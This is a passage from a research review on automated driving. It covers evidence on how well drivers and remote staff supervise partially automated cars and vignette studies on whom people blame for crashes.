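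Some of this is sensible, because if a system fails once in several years, any particular glance at the road is almost certain to be unnecessary. But the driver doesn't know in advance which glance will be needed.

### Crashing into an obstacle in plain sight

Victor and colleagues tested 106 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track. Each sat at the wheel of a car that almost flawlessly steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds before the test car would reach it.

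In the first experiment, 30 people were briefly told to supervise the car and got no reminders. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, one of them for almost 40 seconds. One person was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Nobody crashed, because in this experiment the car braked by itself.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake. Sixteen people read a manual that stressed their duty to intervene, and another 60 had half an hour of training, which explained that the system would not detect objects on the road. The car also reminded them to watch the road if they looked away too long. The reminders made people look at the road much more, but 21 of the 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, still hit the obstacle.

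Reminding people to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help. Of the 30 people who also got these reminders, nine crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who were only reminded to look. One driver who hit the bag had almost started to steer, but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". The people who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, against 3.8 for the others. They gave these ratings afterwards, though, and anyone who had just had to prevent a crash had an obvious reason to rate the car lower.

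Inattention still played some part. In the third experiment, 38 per cent of the people who crashed glanced away at least once in the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who didn't crash. But all five people who crashed in the second experiment were looking ahead throughout the last five seconds.

The experiments may exaggerate how often this would happen on a road. Staff were in the car, there was no other traffic, and a few participants said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. No group drove the same route by hand, so nobody knows how many ordinary drivers would have hit the bag.

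These drivers had the control that Nyholm asks about, since they could steer or brake at any moment. The task was possible, because 72 per cent of them did so in time. But if more than a quarter of people fail after instruction and with reminders, a single failure is weak evidence that the driver was unusually careless. A manufacturer can also foresee such failures. A company that knows how its system performs and how people perform with it understands the danger better than the driver does.

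### A month with the same car

People can also get worse at supervising a system as they get used to it. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) summarises two trials in which volunteers used a car on ordinary roads for about a month. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, ran the trials with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

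*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 29 people drove a 2017 Volvo with the Pilot Assist system for a month. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. Two of the three groups grew more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group was distracted from the start, for more than 30 per cent of the time they used the system.

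In the other trial, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) followed 14 people who had never used such automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla with Autopilot. They drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent, but the rate at which they escalated into stronger alarms fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had learned to answer the reminder quickly, usually by nudging the wheel. They also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each alert.

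The number of warnings alone is not a good measure of inattention, because in about half the cases the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. The averages also hide large differences between drivers. Sixteen times, a driver ignored the whole sequence of alarms until Autopilot locked them out, and one person accounted for 12 of these.

That Tesla checked attention only by measuring the force on the steering wheel. A camera can check where the driver is looking, which the driver can't fake by nudging the wheel. But when IIHS first rated partial automation safeguards in 2024, none of the 14 systems met all its requirements for monitoring drivers (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*). BMW's did not react when something covered the camera or the driver's face, and Mercedes-Benz's had no such camera.

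Since July 7, 2026, the European Union has required new cars to have systems that warn distracted drivers. *Driver-Net* (2025), a paper on using several cameras to judge whether drivers are ready to take over, goes beyond warnings and describes Level 3 cars that would stop somewhere safe if the driver was not ready.

Even a perfect camera would miss the problem on the Volvo test track, where many of the people who crashed were looking in the right direction but had wrong expectations of what the car would do. But cameras change what a company can know. If a car's camera registers that the driver has looked away for ten seconds and the car carries on at full speed, the maker can no longer say it had to assume the driver was watching.

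### How far a car travels before the driver takes over

A Level 3 driver is allowed to look away, so it matters how long they take to start driving again. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. People took an average of 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after a takeover request or an event that called for a response.

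A car at 100 km/h travels 27.8 metres per second (100 ÷ 3.6), so it covers about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds. The table shows the same calculation for some of the other averages.

| Condition | Average takeover time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 2.72 s | 76 m |
| Level 2 systems | 2.14 s | 59 m |
| High urgency | 2.25 s | 63 m |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s | 110 m |
| Holding a phone or other device | 3.61 s | 100 m |
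| Slowest average in any experiment | 19.79 s | 550 m |

Stopping the car from 100 km/h then takes another 55 metres, assuming hard braking on a dry road at 7 metres per second squared. An average driver would travel about 131 metres between the request and stopping, and one holding a phone about 155.

The danger of this delay depends on what the automation does in the meantime. A Level 3 system that has signalled the driver to take over keeps steering while the driver puts down the phone, so those 76 metres may be quite safe. If a Level 2 system has failed to detect a stationary truck, nothing responds to it until the driver does.

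The slowest figure comes from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. The participants seem to have taken longer because they had more time, so the figure doesn't show that people need 20 seconds. More generally, Zhang and colleagues found that people respond faster when the situation is urgent, but found no consistent effect of age.

The average time drivers need to take over is a poor guide for setting a deadline for them to do so. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individuals can take much longer than the mean, and that collisions come from the outliers. In one experiment, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 20 would have needed more than 7.8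 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels over 215 metres in that time.

That experiment is among the 100 articles in a review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They conclude that no fixed time suits everyone. A short deadline makes people overreact, but with a very long one, a driver who sees no danger may take the early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They propose that the car predict how long each driver will need in the situation at hand and add a buffer.

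The idea makes sense for safety but is legally awkward. Under Britain's 2024 Act, a user becomes responsible for the driving once the time to respond has run out. If the car sets that time by predicting how long the user needs, a prediction two seconds too short could make a blameless user guilty of an offence. The user would need to see the prediction to contest it.

A quick takeover isn't necessarily a good one, because takeover time ends when the driver first touches the brake or turns the wheel, and a person can do that without having understood the scene.

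### Takeovers on real roads

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems in ordinary traffic. They studied 6,206 of them closely, leaving out cases where the driver took over only to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

Many of these drivers were clearly supervising, since in 65.6 per cent of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. But the danger often peaked afterwards. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average low point came about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

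This doesn't mean the humans made things worse, since brakes take time to work. But it shows why the moment of disengagement is a bad time to shift liability to the driver. If the carmaker were liable only while the system was active, the driver would be liable for the most dangerous second of a conflict that began under automation.

The recordings cannot show how often supervision fails, because they include only drivers who took over and leave out those who noticed nothing and were lucky. Many recordings also came from people who contributed their own drives, and they may be more enthusiastic about the technology than most owners.

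Interviews have the same bias but give some idea of which errors drivers catch. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a Tesla user says Full Self-Driving Beta drove them home without trouble "until it almost drove into a building", when they grabbed the wheel and braked. Another user braked as the car accelerated towards a moving train.

*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes a study of 26 professional safety drivers who learned from colleagues where the software was weak and steered or braked early to compensate. It also cites the sociologist Jack Stilgoe's concern that such workarounds can hide the flaws from manufacturers and regulators. A good supervisor may therefore make the car look better than it is, and the next supervisor may trust it too much.

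### What drivers think the car will do

A driver's mental model is their idea of what the car can do and how it will behave. It can be wrong in general, as when someone thinks the car brakes for every obstacle, or wrong about what the car is doing at the moment, which researchers call mode confusion. For example, some drivers of Level 2 cars have believed that the automation was driving when it was off. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* lists both mistakes as common problems with these systems.

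Ordinary owners can be wrong about basic features. Some systems allow cooperative steering, which lets the driver adjust the car's position in the lane without switching off the automation. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey in which most drivers believed their own car worked this way, whether or not it did.

Long experience with a system doesn't always correct a person's mental model of it, because a system that works well gives little information about how it fails. *Do you trust me?* describes an experiment in which a person hidden from view, or at least in the back seat, drove a car that participants thought was automated.

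After a couple of hours on public roads, most participants in *Do you trust me?* did not intervene when the car swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. They were right not to, because the car was already avoiding it. On the Volvo track, not intervening led to a crash, and a driver has perhaps a second to tell the two situations apart.

Product names may make matters worse. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" have misled drivers about what the systems can do, and they use the term "autonowashing" for presenting driver assistance as more autonomous than it is. This is plausible, but they base it on other scholars' arguments, not on their own experiment. A clean test would give two groups the same car and instructions, with a different name for the system, and measure how closely each group watched the road. Without such a test, it is hard to separate the effect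 of the name from the effect of advertising or of months in which the car drives well.

The engineering levels don't help drivers much either. Mukherjee and colleagues quote guidance in which the American road safety regulator accepts that an average driver may not be able to tell a very good Level 2 system from a Level 3 system, though only Level 3 allows the driver to look away from the road.

### How much understanding would make blame fair

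Nyholm asks only for macro-level understanding. The 60 people who had classroom training before driving on the Volvo track had this understanding, at least in the sense that they had been told the car would not detect objects on the road. Sixteen of them still hit an object. It seems that a person can know about a limit and still not expect it to matter for the bag ahead, after the car has driven for half an hour without a mistake.

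Whether the driver could recognise the dangerous situation in time to act is therefore a better standard than whether they can repeat the warning. Whether they can do so depends partly on the type of failure. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 people to identify situations that the automation could not handle. They put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner when a failure was predictable than when it was not. No training can teach a driver to anticipate a sudden mechanical fault or a software error with no visible cause.

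Practice also helps. Zhang and colleagues found that people were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in that time. But practice with one failure may not prepare a driver for another. In the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before it reached the bag. This should have warned the drivers, but five of the 16 still hit the bag.

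Blame is easiest to justify when a trained driver ignores a type of failure they have learned to recognise, such as the system not coping with roadworks, and much harder to justify when the car suddenly mishandles something it has handled many times before. Not reading the manual adds to a driver's blame for a crash only if reading it would have made a difference.

The maker bears part of the burden because it knows more about the failures and decides what the car tells the driver. Mukherjee and colleagues mention a proposal by the legal scholars Rachum-Twaig and Perl to give the human in such a car the legal role of "supervisor". The supervisor's liability would depend on whether the system had supplied adequate alerts and information about the road and its own status. This would stop a company from making the human responsible without providing the knowledge needed to exercise that responsibility.

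### Sharing the steering or trading it

One way to keep drivers alert is to leave them some of the driving. George and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in a simulator study of meaningful human control. With shared control, the driver and the automation turned the steering wheel together, and each could sense the other's force. With traded control, the automation gave way when the driver pushed hard enough and gradually took over again once the driver stopped pushing.

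The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36 and mostly from a university, wore virtual reality headsets and overtook slower vehicles on a country road at a fixed 50 km/h. They could steer but not brake. In each of the eight automated trials, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to prevent a collision. After each trial, participants answered questions on a scale from 1 to 10, including how responsible they had felt and whether they had had enough control.

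With shared control, people reacted faster, intervened more often and kept a larger margin from the motorcyclist. This fits the institute's owner survey, in which drivers whose cars allow cooperative steering were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. But drivers may not do what they say they would, and buyers of those cars may differ from other drivers.

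The researchers also predicted that drivers would feel more responsible for the driving when they did more of it, either by taking over more often or by departing further from the automation's path. The experiment supported neither prediction. Of 15 predicted links between behaviour and feelings, it confirmed only that drivers felt less understood by the car when they had to fight it for the steering wheel. People who reacted later felt more in control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

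Despite this failure, the feeling of responsibility may still be related to driving behaviour. Twenty-four people is a small sample, and a single question may be too crude to measure the feeling. Ratings of responsibility were also fairly high under both kinds of control, which left less room for them to vary.

George and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the high ratings. They had told participants beforehand to intervene when the car behaved unsafely, and that instruction seems to have been enough to make people feel responsible, whether or not they could do the job well. Drivers' feelings may therefore be a poor guide to who is responsible. A driver may sincerely accept responsibility for a car they had little chance of controlling, or feel in control because they reacted late and had to pull hard on the wheel.

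### Rare failures and short experiments

The participants in that simulator met a failure in every automated trial, or roughly one every 100 seconds. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin worried about a danger that arises perhaps once in two million kilometres, which is 20,000 hours of driving at 100 km/h, or ten years of full-time work. Experimenters cannot keep someone in a simulator that long, so they have to fit the failures into an hour or two. Participants who know they are in an experiment probably also expect something to happen.

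That makes people look more alert than they would be on an ordinary commute. But nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so participants may also take risks or let the car go wrong out of curiosity. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between experiments.

Only five of the 129 takeover studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues compare the average of 2.72 seconds with an average of 1.14 seconds, which they calculate from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had recorded. They take this as a sign that simulators and real cars can give quite different results. But the manufacturers' drivers were probably test drivers, who had more training than the public and were expecting trouble, so the difference may be due as much to the drivers as to the simulators.

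Short trials also miss habits that take weeks to form. A one-hour test of the 2020 Tesla would have recorded drivers responding to reminders, but not how they learned to do what the reminders required and then look away again.

### Supervising from another building

Unlike the drivers in these experiments, remote staff can't feel the car brake or hear a horn behind it, and they see only what the cameras send. The experiments are a reason to expect boredom and misplaced trust among remote staff too, but they don't measure how well people supervise from a control room. To measure that, experimenters would have to vary the delay on the video link, the information on the screen and the number of cars each person supervises.

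Suppose half a second passes between something happening on the road and the remote driver's command reaching the car, not counting the driver's reaction time. At 100 km/h, the car travels 14 metres in that time. At 10 mph, which Tesla told Senator Markey is the fastest its remote staff may drive, it travels about 2.2 metres. A low speed limit therefore removes much of the danger from delay, although 2.2 metres is still enough to hit someone who steps out in front of the car.

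Situation awareness is harder to measure. A driver who looks up from a phone has felt the last bend and may remember the truck in the next lane. A remote assistant who opens a request from one of many cars may have no idea what happened a moment ago. Reaction time is also the wrong measure for remote assistance, because the car is often waiting and a careful answer matters more than a quick one. In the Austin school bus case, the agent answered the question incorrectly. A useful experiment would count such errors and test whether more camera views or a few seconds of earlier video reduced them.

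The number of cars per person matters because requests for help can overlap. Suppose, using made-up figures, that each car needs help 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With 10 cars, two or more will need help at once about 1.6 per cent of the time. With 20 cars, it is about 6 per cent, so doubling the fleet nearly quadruples the time in which some car has to wait. Real requests are not independent, though. A power cut that switches off the traffic lights could leave half the fleet needing help in the same minute.

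Giving each person fewer cars would shorten the queue of requests, but if the job includes continuous monitoring, it could also bring back the boredom that Bainbridge described. The best number of cars is therefore probably different for someone who watches them all day and someone who only answers requests.

George and colleagues suggest that companies and licensing bodies could adapt their method to test remote operators. They add that the test must use well-designed automation, because otherwise the test would measure how people cope with a bad system rather than how competent they are.

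## Experiments and surveys on whom people blame

People who hear about a crash on the news rarely know, for example, that more than a quarter of the drivers who had to steer around an obstacle on the Volvo track hit it, even after instruction and with reminders. To find out whom people blame, psychologists write vignettes, short stories about invented crashes, and change one detail at a time. One group reads that the driver had to supervise the car, another reads that she did not, and both rate how responsible she was, usually from 0 to 100. Because the stories are assigned at random, a large gap between the groups' ratings is probably due to the detail that changed.

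Real crashes never allow such a clean comparison, so vignettes are a good way to test whether people care about the things Nyholm asks about. But participants spend only a few minutes on a story they know is invented, and "responsible" is vague. Some researchers deliberately use one question to cover causal, moral and legal responsibility as well as the duties of a role. A rating of 75 may then mean that the driver deserved blame, or only that watching the road was her job.

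### When the driver and the car both make mistakes

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies that use stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Almost 5,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. The car has a main driver and a backup that watches the main driver and corrects mistakes, and either can be a human or a machine. In the central story, the main driver fails to swerve and the backup fails to step in.

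The table gives the average ratings from the first study, which had 786 American participants. The ratings combine answers about blame with answers about who caused the death, and come from an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018).

| Main driver and backup | Main driver's rating | Backup's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human, human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
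| Human, machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine, human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine, machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

The human's rating is between 72 and 78 in every row, whether the human drove or only supervised, and whether the partner was a human or a machine. The machine's rating is about 68 when two machines share the car and drops by 11 to 15 points when a human replaces one of them. Having a human in the car therefore reduces the blame on the machine, but the supervisor does not seem to get extra blame because the partner is a machine.

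The gap in blame between human and machine varied across the five studies. It was about 17 points in each of the first two, but fell to 3.6 in the third, where the choice was between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The last two studies presented the story as a realistic newspaper article. The gap was 10.7 points among 375 participants, but only 2.6 (margin of error roughly 1 to 4) among 2,000 people chosen to represent the American population. People in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups blamed the human more, so the direction is fairly consistent, but the difference is tiny on a 100-point scale. The national sample is probably the best starting point for anyone citing these studies as proof that the public lets carmakers off.

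Participants were not lenient towards machines in general. In another story, a machine acting as backup wrongly swerved into a pedestrian while the human was driving correctly. Its rating was 83.9, close to the 86.9 for a human who made the same mistake.

That story has no real counterpart for driver assistance. Awad and colleagues point out that when the machine drives and a human supervises, it is always the human's job to correct the machine's mistakes. So when a mistake by the car ends in a crash, the human has almost always failed to intervene too. The exception is a failure too sudden for anyone to correct, which none of the stories included.

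### A duty to supervise

In the machine-and-human car, the human had both a duty to watch and the power to intervene, so the ratings can't separate the effects of the two. *Plenty of blame to go around* (Copp, Cabell and Kemmelmeier, 2021) varied the duty by itself. Its story is based on the 2018 crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Kate, a test driver with a good record, is looking at her phone when the car kills a pedestrian who is crossing illegally. Some participants read that the company's technology needed constant human oversight, and others read that it did not. A third group read that the self-driving mode was off. Copp and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 310 and then 260 people.

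| Average responsibility rating | Oversight required | Oversight not required | Self-driving mode off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, first experiment | 74.2 | 61.3 | 74.2 |
| Driver, second experiment | 60.3 | 49.8 | 65.5 |
| Company, first experiment | 51.6 | 64.2 | 39.5 |
| Company, second experiment | 59.3 | 56.6 | 34.1 |

The duty to supervise raised the driver's rating by 13 points in the first experiment and by 10 or 11 in the second. This is the clearest evidence that people care about Nyholm's first question. In the first experiment, participants assigned exactly as much responsibility to a supervisor who looked at her phone as to a driver who did the same with the automation off.

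It is less clear whether imposing the duty helps the company. Its rating was 13 points lower with the duty in the first experiment but slightly higher in the second, and Copp and colleagues could not explain the difference. The answers about criminal responsibility were also mixed. In the first experiment, 33 per cent of participants wanted to hold the chief executive criminally responsible when the company required oversight, and 49 per cent when it did not. In the second, the figures were 55 and 48 per cent.

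Kate's rating was still about 50 or 61 when nobody had told her to watch the road. Participants may have thought that a professional test driver should watch anyway, or that it isn't sensible to look at a phone in a prototype.

The effect of supervision also appears outside driving. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021), 3,315 Americans judged harms caused by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war. The story described the program or robot as either supervised by a human or completely autonomous. Participants considered the supervisor more responsible, more aware and more deserving of punishment when the machine was supervised. They rated the other people and companies connected with the machine, such as its manufacturer, higher on all three when it was autonomous. This fits the idea that supervision moves blame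 from companies to a person, but findings about medicine and war may not apply to cars.

People whose jobs might one day include supervising a self-driving vehicle seem to accept responsibility for it. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, November 2026) reports a survey of 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi told the staff that nobody on board an autonomous ambulance would need to use the wheel or pedals, then asked who would be most responsible if it crashed.

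For ordinary trips, 21 of the 34 chose the crew on board, eight the driving system or its manufacturer, and five the fire department. For emergency runs, the numbers were 19, nine and six. Those who chose the crew both times gave it about 85 per cent of the responsibility.

The answers hardly changed between ordinary and emergency driving, although the staff trusted the ambulance less on emergency runs. They seem to have been thinking about the crew's role rather than what the crew could do in a particular crash. But the questionnaire did not specify whether the crew could have intervened, and only one respondent had ridden in a driverless vehicle. Another respondent refused to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash that happened while it was on.

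### Drivers who could hardly have taken over

Niek Beckers and colleagues at Delft recruited 250 people for *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) and used the answers of 238. In every story, a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and asks the driver to take over at once. The driver fails to, and the car crashes. Beforehand, the driver is either paying full attention, distracted for a few seconds, or distracted for longer. Some distractions are deliberate, such as reading the news on the car's screen, and others are accidental, such as daydreaming about a holiday.

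Participants rated the driver's awareness of the situation, the driver's ability to take control, and the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer. In the statistical model that Beckers and colleagues fitted, the baseline values are 78.4 for the driver's responsibility, 49.9 for awareness and 30.0 for ability. These are not averages. As the equations are written, for instance, the 30.0 describes a driver with no awareness at all. Working the equations through for the two kinds of driver gives these approximate ratings:

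| | Attentive driver | Distracted driver |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation | 81 | 34 |
| Ability to take control | 75 | 41 |
| Responsibility for the crash | 73 | 86 |

Participants understood that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but held that driver more responsible. Whether the distraction was deliberate made no clear difference. Participants held the car and the manufacturer far less responsible than the driver, by 55 to 65 points in the model, and did not shift blame to either when the driver was less able to act.

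Beckers and colleagues think responsibility should match ability, so they conclude from these ratings that people blame drivers too much. That is not obviously right, because someone who reads the news for several minutes has chosen to become less able to drive, like the drunk driver in the tracing argument, though the choice is less serious. Daydreaming is a much better excuse, since automation itself makes the mind wander, and the participants do seem too harsh on drivers who daydream.

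The paper's title also claims more than the experiment showed. The stories never specified that the crash was unavoidable. Participants rated the distracted driver's ability at about 41 out of 100, so many presumably thought the driver had some chance of avoiding the crash. The claim that such drivers cannot reasonably avoid the crash comes from earlier research on attention, which the participants had not read.

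Other evidence suggests that people care more about whether the driver had the means to take over than about whether the driver could really have used them. Copp and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by McManus and Rutchick in which a car's owner had a switch to override the automation. Participants blamed the owner about as much as they blamed someone driving an ordinary car. Beckers and colleagues cite several studies in which people shifted blame towards the car or its manufacturer when the person inside had no switch, wheel or pedals. People may therefore blame a driver who had half a second to reach the brake pedal nearly as much as one who could have used it all along.

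### Passengers with no controls

In *Human and machine drivers*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023) also found that people hold the human less responsible as automation increases, partly because they think the human has less control. If blame depended only on control, people would not blame a robotaxi passenger.

In practice, people assign passengers some responsibility. In the second study by Awad and colleagues, participants gave the person in a fully automated car a rating of about 30 to 33 for a pedestrian's death. This rating is less severe than it looks, because in one story they gave the carmaker's side 36 when a human driver in an ordinary car failed to swerve. People seem to assign some responsibility to anyone connected with a death if a researcher asks about them.

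A better test compares robotaxi passengers with people whom almost everyone considers innocent. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) compared them with ordinary taxi passengers in seven experiments with 2,668 people in China and South Korea. In the scenarios, a vehicle injured a pedestrian while its passenger looked at a phone. The passenger was either the owner of a fully automated car or a customer in a robotaxi or ordinary taxi. The automated cars had no steering wheel or pedals. In most of the experiments, participants divided 10 points of responsibility between the passenger and another party, such as the manufacturer or the taxi driver.

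Participants held robotaxi passengers more responsible than taxi passengers by 0.67 standard deviations, and private owners more responsible than taxi passengers by 1.07. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average participant judging a robotaxi passenger was harsher than about three quarters of those judging a taxi passenger, and the average participant judging an owner was harsher than about 86 per cent of them. Participants who imagined themselves as the passenger gave the same pattern of answers, although people usually judge themselves leniently.

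Contrary to Zhai and colleagues' prediction, people did not mistakenly believe that a robotaxi passenger has more control than a taxi passenger. But they did think that a robotaxi passenger should have foreseen what might happen, and this belief accounted for roughly two fifths of the difference in blame. The explanation is plausible, but the direction of causation is uncertain, since people who already blame the passenger may then add that the passenger should have known.

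Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin discuss a similar idea, that users are responsible for taking a risk, and their objection about luck applies here too. Also, if the robotaxi is safer than the taxi, the taxi passenger took the bigger risk.

In one of the seven experiments, which comes close to testing activation, the customer had ordered the car by phone and was still waiting for it when it hit the pedestrian. Robotaxi and taxi customers then got about the same amount of blame. If ordering the car were what mattered, the waiting customer should have been blamed as much as one on board. Owners were still blamed slightly more than robotaxi customers, by about half a point out of 10, so ownership seems to matter even when the owner is not in the car. None of these studies varied only who switched the automation on, so they provide little evidence about the test that Nevada's regulators chose in 2012.

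### What the driver knew and what the owner chose

Foreseeability is also the factor in these experiments closest to Nyholm's question about understanding. In explaining their ratings, many of Beckers's participants wrote that the driver should have known the automation could fail, that the manual set out what drivers must do, or that the driver had chosen to use such a car. A few, who held the driver less responsible, mentioned that people are easily distracted and react slowly.

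So people seem to expect users to understand the car's limits, but participants were judging what the driver ought to have known. To learn whether actual knowledge raises blame, researchers would need to compare a driver who had read about a particular fault with one who could not have known of it.

There is also some evidence that choosing how the car drives affects blame. McManus and Rutchick found that participants blamed an owner who had programmed the car himself more than one whose car ran the manufacturer's program. In their stories, a death was unavoidable and the program determined who died, so the result may not apply to an owner who only picks a brisk acceleration setting. These experiments covered people in or waiting for the car, the car itself and companies, but not an employee monitoring the car from a control room.

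### The moral crumple zone

Drivers may be acting as what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral crumple zones* (2019), she argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly protect the technology and its makers, by absorbing blame for a failure that the human could barely control.

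The experiments support some parts of her claim better than others. The nearest human often gets the most blame, as happened in Delft, in most of the comparisons by Awad and colleagues, and at the fire station in Himeji. But in Copp's second experiment, when the company required oversight, participants held the driver, the company and the pedestrian about equally responsible. In the national American sample, the human got the most blame by only a very small margin.

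The results from China and South Korea fit Elish's idea. In an ordinary taxi the driver is the obvious person to blame, but in a driverless one the passenger is the nearest human. Zhai and colleagues admit that closeness to the accident might explain some of their result. Even so, they describe their participants as giving passengers only a secondary share of the blame, so most of it went elsewhere.

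Elish's argument also depends on the claim that blaming the human protects the company, and the evidence on this conflicts. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed a machine less when it shared control of the car with a human. In Lima's experiment, people blamed the manufacturer and others less when a human supervised. But in the Delft study, people blamed the company no less when the driver was more distracted, and in one of Copp's two experiments, the human's duty to supervise did not reduce the blame on the company.

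Blame first placed on the machine can also shift to a person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases about generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping call made with a cloned voice. At first, the jurors could assign a share of the fault to the AI system, and 36 per cent did. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or to the person who had used the AI.

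If jurors in a car case behaved in the same way, a Florida statute that calls the driving system the operator would not necessarily lead them to blame the company behind it. But jurors may well behave differently, because the victims in the AI cases had sometimes been careless themselves, while a pedestrian on a crossing may have done nothing wrong.

The hardest part of Elish's claim to test is that the human gets too much blame. Ratings can show how much blame people assign, but deciding how much is right requires an ethical argument. A high rating may be fair for a driver who promised to watch the road but read the news for several minutes. The case for a moral crumple zone is strongest when the driver was attentive but not quick enough, and participants in Delft still rated such a driver at about 73.

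### Do these ratings predict juries?

In the United States, juries help to set safety standards by deciding when companies must pay. Awad and colleagues conclude from their results that carmakers will feel too little pressure to improve their designs if jurors blame the driver whenever both driver and car make mistakes. They compare this with the years before the 1960s, when courts blamed crashes on drivers and manufacturers had little reason to make cars that protected people in a collision. They suggest that federal safety rules, rather than juries, might have to make carmakers improve their designs.

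The small gap in their national sample weakens this argument. Participants rated the human at about 68 to 70 and the machine at 66 or 67. If they had instead divided a fixed total of fault in those proportions, the company would have owed almost half the damages. Real jurors also hear experts and lawyers, argue with one another, and sometimes see a company's internal documents. In 2025 a Florida jury in the Benavides case assigned Tesla part of the fault for a fatal Autopilot crash, although the driver had been distracted.

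There are also signs of the opposite bias. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) report that judges considered identical injuries more serious when a self-driving car had caused them. They warn that judges might make the manufacturers and owners of such cars pay more than those of ordinary cars. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Franklin and others in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. It seems that a machine may get more blame than a human when each drives alone, but less when they share the car. A robotaxi company and a maker of driver assistance systems should therefore expect different treatment from the same jury.

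Experiments with invented stories do seem to reflect how people react to real crashes. Zhai and colleagues mention research in which they analysed public reactions to the 2018 crash in Arizona and then ran an experiment based on it. In both, people held the test driver more responsible than Uber, which was testing the car. According to Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, a 2025 study of social media comments by Sun, Chen and Zhang found a wider range of targets, including driving systems, human drivers and the publicity for the cars. Publicity would appear in a vignette only if the researchers thought to include it.

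### Can the public be wrong about who is responsible?

These studies show whom people blame, but a majority can be wrong about who deserves blame, just as it can be wrong about how long a driver takes to react. One could conclude that the ratings are useful to a company estimating its legal costs, or to a government expecting public anger, but that a philosopher can ignore them. Lima and colleagues found that people want to punish machines while doubting that the punishment would deter the machines or serve as retribution. This finding is relevant to Danaher's retribution gap, but it does not make a machine a fitting target for punishment.

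Philosophers can't easily dismiss ordinary judgments, though, because they rely on them. Nyholm expects readers to agree that the adult is responsible for the bank robbery, and Matthias expects them to agree about the exploding candle. If a philosopher's intuition counts as evidence, the considered judgments of 2,000 people should count for something too. Responsibility also depends partly on what people in a society may reasonably demand of one another, and they have some authority to decide that. Lima and colleagues add a practical reason to consider these judgments. A law that strays too far from what people believe may end up as "law in the books" that has little to do with their behaviour.

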